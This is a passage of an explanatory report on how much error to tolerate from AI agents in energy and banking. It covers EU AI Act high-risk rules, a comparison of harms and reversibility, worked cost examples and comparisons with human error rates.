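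In 2024, the nuclear regulators of the US, the UK and Canada published joint principles for AI that account for how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. The OCC, a US bank regulator, suggests nearly the same two factors for banks.

### Credit and electricity under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which is binding, classifies evaluating a person's creditworthiness or setting their credit score as a high-risk use. The category excludes assessments of companies and systems that detect financial fraud. It therefore covers an agent that scores a manufacturer's employees for mortgages, but not one that analyzes the manufacturer's accounts for a business loan.

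The high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. A safety component protects people, property or the infrastructure. A system that detects dangerous conditions and triggers a shutdown could qualify, but an agent that summarizes maintenance records for planners probably would not.

The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It doesn't give a number, so it leaves open how accurate a credit score should be. Suppliers do have to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, which lets a bank compare products. The rules on oversight also mention automation bias, which most guidance doesn't. Breaking the high-risk rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

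Under the Act, these rules were originally due to apply to both uses from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027. On that timetable, the high-risk rules don't yet apply to lenders or electricity suppliers, but other laws already do, including those on data protection and consumer credit.

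### Is energy stricter than finance?

Less error is acceptable in the most dangerous energy tasks than in finance, because a mistake on the grid can injure people. But both industries also have many tasks in which errors do little harm.

| Use | Possible harm | Reversibility | Time to react | Who bears the loss | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research summary | A poor decision | Usually easy | Days | The firm | The firm |
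| Large payment | Loss of the whole sum | Hard once the recipient withdraws it | Minutes to hours | The bank or its customer | The bank, under supervision |
| Consumer credit decision | Wrongful refusal | Partial | Weeks | The applicant | Lawmakers and the lender |
| Maintenance summary | A wasted visit or a missed fault | Usually easy | Days to weeks | The utility | The utility |
| Grid outage study | Overloaded lines | Easy before the outage starts | Hours to days | The utility and its customers | The utility, under NERC standards |
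| Command to equipment | Injury or blackout | Often impossible | Seconds to minutes | Workers and the public | Regulators and the operator |
| Medical diagnosis | Death or needless treatment | Often impossible | Minutes to months | The patient | Regulators and clinicians |
| Court filing | A penalty or a lost case | Partial | Days to weeks | The client and the lawyer | The courts |

Suppose a utility's agent writes maintenance summaries and 2% contain an error, which usually costs $300 in wasted work, so the average loss is $6 per summary. A bank's agent prepares payments of $5 million each and gets only one in 10,000 wrong, but each error loses the whole sum, so the average loss is $500 per payment. To match the utility's average loss, the bank's agent could make only about one error in 830,000 payments, so the bank needs a much stricter limit for this task than the utility needs for its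 summaries.

The comparison changes if a wrong summary can hide a serious fault. If one in every 1,000 wrong summaries leads to a $10 million breakdown, the average loss rises by $200 per summary. The utility should then set separate error limits for summaries about office air conditioning and summaries about turbines, because a single limit would be too strict for the first or too loose for the second.

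Energy companies have a stronger case than banks for accepting less error when a mistake can kill people or black out a city, because the victims usually had no say in using the agent and money can't fully compensate them. A bank can refund a customer for a misdirected payment, and the loss may never go beyond the bank. This difference is smaller when many banks use the same model, because a shared error could disturb a whole market before any one bank could correct it.

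Who pays for errors also affects how much error a firm will accept. If customers bear most of the loss, a firm that counts only its own costs will set its limit too high, which is a good reason for a regulator to set it instead. Insurance can also shift the loss, but American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in standard policies. A firm therefore shouldn't assume that its existing insurance would cover an agent's mistake. The same report found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though from a low base, because few people used generative AI in 2021.

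Medicine accepts some errors with severe consequences. Regulators approve tests that miss some cases of a disease if the benefits outweigh the risks, since requiring a test that never misses would leave patients with no test. Courts are far less tolerant of invented legal citations. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers submitted cases that ChatGPT had made up and then stood by them. How much error is reasonable depends partly on how easily someone could have prevented it. A missed cancer is much worse than a false citation, but a lawyer can look up a case in a minute, while doctors have no quick way to rule out every cancer.

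### Zero error and the human baseline

A demand for zero errors is reasonable when ordinary software can check every case. For example, a bank can require every figure in a memo to link to an existing record, and block any memo that fails this check. Requiring every judgment in the memo to be right would be unreasonable, because no test could confirm this and the bank's own staff couldn't meet the standard.

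For other work, supporters of AI argue that an agent only has to make fewer mistakes than the people who do the job now. People make mistakes even in simple tasks. A 1983 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handbook gives the chance of misreading a dial as about 3 in 1,000, and a digital display as about 1 in 1,000. Many of the handbook's figures come from expert judgment, but most firms have even less to go on, because few measure how often their own staff are wrong. The Idaho comparison doesn't measure staff error either, since it treated the staff's classifications as correct.

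A comparison of error rates has to cover the whole process, including any checks. Suppose that staff get 30 of 10,000 payments wrong and an agent gets 10 wrong. If a second employee checks each staff payment and catches 80% of the errors, only 6 wrong payments get through, so replacing both employees with the agent would raise the number to 10. Keeping the second employee to check the agent's work might cut its errors to 2, but only if that person caught the same share of them.

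The severity of errors matters as well as their number. If the 30 human errors cost $1,000 each and the agent's 10 cost $10,000 each, the agent makes a third as many errors but loses more than three times as much money. Human errors also tend to be scattered, because different employees misread different documents. An agent can repeat one misreading in every case with the same format, which may harm thousands of customers on the same day, so a regulator could fairly ask an agent to do better than the average employee. But once a firm finds the cause of a repeated error, it can often correct all the affected cases, which is harder with scattered errors.

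Not using AI also has drawbacks. For example, a utility's inspection reports might describe 100 serious faults a year. If its engineers have time to read only 60% of the reports and recognize 95% of the faults in them, they find 57. An agent that reads every report but recognizes only 85% of the faults finds 85. A utility that rejected the agent for being less accurate than its engineers would miss 28 more faults. It would probably be best for the engineers to keep reading as many reports as they can and use the agent for the rest.

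The OCC similarly notes that AI can improve banks' fraud detection and speed up customer service. A bank would have to measure these possible benefits in its own work before using them to justify a higher error limit. It should also count false alarms, since an agent that finds more fraud by freezing thousands of innocent customers' accounts shifts harm from fraud victims to those customers.

This argument is strongest when the agent looks for problems that nobody would otherwise have time to find, and much weaker when it would replace something that already works. CISA and its partners advise infrastructure operators to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before turning to AI. A protective relay, for example, can detect a fault on a power line and signal the circuit breaker to open in a fraction of a second. An agent that replaced the relay would have to be more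 reliable than the relay, regardless of how often a person would get it wrong.
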